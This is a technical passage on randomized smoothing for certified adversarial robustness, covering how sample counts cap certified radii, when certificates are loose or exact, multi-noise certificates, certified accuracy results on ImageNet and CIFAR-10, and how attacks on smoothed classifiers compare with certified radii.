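With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower limit for p is 98.9% and the certified radius is 2.29σ, close to the 2.33σ that p = 99% would give. With 99 votes out of 100, the lower limit is 91.1% and the radius is 1.35σ.

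Step 4 treats all the other labels as one, so the algorithm abstains when A gets 45% of the votes, even if no other label gets more than 10%. The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability p₂ and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is 0.58σ for p = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.10.

Using the runner-up requires confidence limits for several labels at once. The usual correction divides α by the number of labels, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the first sample to merge unlikely labels into groups, then divides α by the number of groups instead. There are typically three to five groups, so the same draws give tighter limits.

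Predicting a label takes fewer draws than certifying a radius. The prediction algorithm abstains unless the most frequent label leads the second by a statistically significant margin. With 100 draws split between two labels and α = 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67 draws. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the algorithm abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds to certify an image.

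The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that uses the exact probabilities. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, point out that the classifier used in practice votes over a finite number of noisy samples, so it can give different answers to the same input. Suppose p is 99% at x. At 95% of the certified radius, p could fall to 55%. A majority vote over 100 draws would then fail to choose A about 18% of the time, counting ties as failures. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving the input to where the vote is nearly tied.

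### The limit set by the number of draws

Even if all n draws give the same label, the lower confidence bound on p is only α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Draws, all with the same label | Largest certified radius, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Even for a classifier that gives every input the same label, 100,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 draws, and 5σ takes about 24 million. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, 24 million draws would take more than seven hours per ImageNet image.

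Cohen and colleagues considered the splitting method of Webb and colleagues for very small flip rates but did not use it, because it appeared to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

A larger σ raises the limit, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy images, but accuracy on unperturbed images still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

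### Exact for flat boundaries, loose for curved ones

For a linear classifier with two labels, smoothing changes nothing, because more than half of the noise always stays on x's side of the plane. The top-label probability is p = Φ(Δ/σ), and the theorem gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(Δ/σ)) = Δ.

For a plane at distance 1, the certificate is exact for every σ, and any shortfall comes from sampling. With 100,000 draws, the certified radius is typically 0.985 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1, all the draws agree and the radius is capped at 0.38. At σ = 10, the vote is only 54% to 46%, and the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius to 0.88.

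The certificate is loose when the decision boundary curves, even if p is known exactly. For example, suppose the base classifier gives label A inside a ball centred on x that contains 99% of the noisy copies, and another label outside it. By symmetry, the smoothed classifier's boundary is also a sphere around x, and its radius is easy to calculate.

| d | Base boundary distance | Smoothed boundary distance | Certified radius |
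|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4σ | 3.1σ | 2.33σ |
| 784 | 29.6σ | 9.8σ | 2.33σ |
| 3,072 | 57.1σ | 13.6σ | 2.33σ |
| 150,528 | 390σ | 35.8σ | 2.33σ |

The certificate is calculated as if all the flips lay in the direction of the attack, but here they lie in every direction. In high dimension, a step of length t is almost perpendicular to most noise vectors and lengthens them by only about t²/(2σ√d). The attacker therefore has to go much further than the certified radius of 2.33σ to push half of the noisy copies out of the ball. The distance needed is 1.3 times the certified radius in three dimensions and about 15 times for an ImageNet photograph.

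For a ball of fixed size, increasing the noise eventually shrinks the certified radius. Once σ exceeds about 1/√d times the ball's radius, most noisy copies fall outside the ball and no radius can be certified. When σ is smaller, the number of samples limits the certified radius. With the best σ and 100,000 draws, the certified radius is at most 81% of the ball's radius for d = 3, 12% for d = 784 and 6.6% for d = 3,072. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also reports that the largest certified radius for bounded regions falls as the dimension grows. For cone-shaped regions, too much noise also reduces the certified radius to zero.

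### No guarantee for the unsmoothed network

Smoothing moves the boundary much closer to x in the ball example, but it can also move the boundary much further away. The earlier digit image has a boundary at distance 0.01, and its label flips only for perturbations within 45 degrees of one direction. With σ = 0.25, all 100,000 draws would keep the label, and the certified radius would be 0.95. That radius is correct for the smoothed classifier, but the base network still changes its label under a perturbation of length 0.01, so the certificate does not protect it when it is used without the noise.

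Maho and colleagues use an approximation from reliability engineering to show that the direction in which smoothing shifts the decision boundary depends on the curvature of the base boundary. If the base boundary bends around the image, smoothing brings it closer, and if it bends away, smoothing pushes it further out. They measured the effect for one photograph and a ResNet-50 along the direction of an attack on the base network, and found that the smoothed boundary lay about 4.0 beyond the base boundary.

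### One noise distribution and several

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) distinguish how much a certificate underestimates robustness from how robust the smoothed classifier is. They define the perfect certificate as the lowest probability that label A can have after any perturbation of length up to ε, given full knowledge of the base classifier. A noise-based certificate gives the lowest such probability over all base classifiers that respond to the noise in the same way. Either certificate guarantees label A if its probability is above one half. The underestimation is the difference between the two probabilities.

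Their main theorem concerns noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. The input x sits at the tip of a cone, and the base classifier gives every point in the cone the other label. The underestimation grows as the cone gets narrower. For a cone of zero width, the region with the other label has no volume, so the perfect certificate is 100%.

The noise reveals only the labels inside the ball around x. After a perturbation of length ε, part of the shifted ball lies outside the original one, and the certificate has to assume that every point there has the other label. The probability it can guarantee is therefore the share of volume that the two balls have in common, which is

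I_s((d + 1)/2, 1/2), with s = 1 − (ε/2r)².

For ε = 0.1r, this is 92.5% for d = 3, 16% for d = 784 and 0.6% for d = 3,072. The certificate fails in the last two cases even though no perturbation could change the smoothed label. For d = 784, even a cone that extends 45 degrees from its axis, like the one in the digit example, leads to an underestimate of about 84 percentage points.

Gaussian noise works well on this example because it reaches every point in space, so a very small flip rate implies a large radius. It can still underestimate robustness badly when the boundary bends around x, as the ball example shows.

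Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether the certificate underestimates the robustness of trained networks. If the certificate from one uniform noise distribution is the best possible, the probability of A must fall as the noise radius grows. They compared two radii, 0.05 apart, on CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that the certificate underestimates their robustness. Sampling error may inflate this share, because when the two true probabilities are almost equal, chance alone can make the estimate at the larger radius higher in up to half of the cases.

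Their remedy is to collect information with several noise distributions while smoothing with only one. The smoothed classifier does not change, so its accuracy does not fall. Each extra distribution rules out some of the base classifiers that the certificate had to allow for, so the guarantee can only improve. In the cone example, adding a second noise distribution on a ball of radius 1.1r would raise the certificate to 100% for ε = 0.1r if the flip rate in that ball were exactly zero, because the ball contains every shifted ball.

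Sampling cannot establish that the flip rate is exactly zero, which matters a great deal in high dimension. After 100,000 draws without a flip, the rate could still be 0.007%. For d = 3,072, the shifted ball occupies about 10⁻¹²⁷ of the larger one, so all of it could have the other label without contradicting the sample. The second distribution then adds nothing. In three dimensions, the same sample would guarantee that more than 99.9% of the shifted ball keeps the original label.

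Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close to the perfect one as desired. Their proof divides space into a grid of small cubes and samples each cube separately, so the number of distributions grows exponentially with d. Prior knowledge about the boundary reduces this number. For example, if the tester knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two uniform distributions determine its angle and hence the perfect certificate. Nobody has such knowledge about an image network, but Ettedgui and colleagues suggest that a limited number of concentric noises might map the kinks of a ReLU network.

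Computing the worst base classifier for several distributions is also difficult. With n uniform distributions, at most 2ⁿ candidate regions need checking, but their probabilities depend on d-dimensional volumes that can be too small for a computer to represent. With Gaussian noise, symmetry reduces the sampling to two dimensions, but fitting one constant for each distribution remains a hard optimisation problem. The paper leaves a practical implementation to future work.

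### Other ways of measuring perturbations

In d dimensions, the largest cube inside a Euclidean ball of radius R allows every colour value to change by up to R/√d. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote of 100,000 draws, the certified Euclidean radius is 1.9, which allows a change of up to 8.8/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3/255 on ImageNet.

Other noise distributions don't help much. As Ettedgui and colleagues summarise, Kumar and colleagues proved that for the ℓ_k norm with k > 2, the largest radius that certain families of noise can certify shrinks like 1/d^(1/2 − 1/k) as the dimension d grows. For the ℓ_∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one value, the rate is 1/√d. Later work extended the result to more noise distributions. Blum and colleagues similarly concluded that, in high dimension, noise strong enough to certify a fixed change per colour value leaves the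 classifier useless.

These limits assume a fixed σ, but larger images can sometimes tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 photograph reduces independent noise by a factor of four and leaves a recognisable 56 × 56 image. In principle, σ could then grow in proportion to √d, keeping the certified change per colour value the same. But researchers use similar values of σ, between 0.25 and 1, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

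A Euclidean certificate also holds at the same radius in the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of a perturbation's absolute entries), but uniform noise does better. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 55% on ImageNet at an ℓ₁ radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 4. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, against 29.2% for uniform noise. However, the new method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network instead of counting votes, so a radius is a certificate only if the resulting probabilities are valid bounds.

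### Certified accuracy in 2025

Recent systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, and then classify the result. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adds a second smoothed classifier that chooses σ for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ is stable and the radius within which the label is stable. The failure probabilities of these two guarantees are added together. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes about 60% longer than with a single σ.

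The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws per image and chose the best σ for each radius. The other results come from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Denoising, σ = 1 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
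| Multiscale, an earlier method with several σ | 55.8% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

At the two smaller radii, dual smoothing beats the earlier method that uses several σ, but a single σ of 0.5 beats both. Choosing σ for each image therefore helps by letting one classifier cover a wider range of radii.

The 0% in the table comes from the number of draws. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 draws, no image can have a certified radius above 1.6, however robust the smoothed classifier is. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.8, so certified accuracy falls from 35.3% at a radius of 0.75 to zero at 1.0.

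The number of draws also distorts the average certified radius, a common summary that counts misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of them. With 100,000 draws, each correctly labeled image gets a radius of 3.81σ, so the average over all images is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

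### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Attacking the smoothed classifier tests how close the certified radius R is to the actual distance to the decision boundary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports such a test on ImageNet with σ = 0.25. A gradient-based attack found adversarial perturbations within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. The boundary is therefore at most 2R away for at least about half of these images. For the rest, either the boundary is farther away or the attack missed a shorter perturbation.

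Maho and colleagues found a far larger gap. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using only the predicted labels, with up to 2,000 queries each, and needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Their networks and noise levels were partly different, but the weaker attack probably accounts for much of the larger gap. Perturbations had to be longer when the classifier used fewer draws per vote, because random answers near the boundary mislead the attacker's search, even though the ideal classifier's boundary stays the same.

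Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do not measure the slack precisely either. Delattre and colleagues plotted certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack and found a clear gap. They attribute part of it to the theorem's worst case, which jumps abruptly between labels, while a real network's scores change gradually. Accuracy computed with a radius that accounts for this gradual change came closer to the accuracy under attack. That radius is only an estimate, because their search for the network's steepest local slope can miss steeper ones. They also expect the accuracy under attack to be slightly too high, because the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

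*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that smoothed detectors of network attacks withstood 91.4% to 100% of adversarial inputs, while their certified accuracies were between 59.4% and 81.7%. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative confidence bound computed from only 200 samples. The gap could also arise because the attacks were designed against a different model, and because the 91.4% to 100% figures count only inputs that the detector had classified correctly, while certified accuracy normally counts errors on clean inputs as failures.
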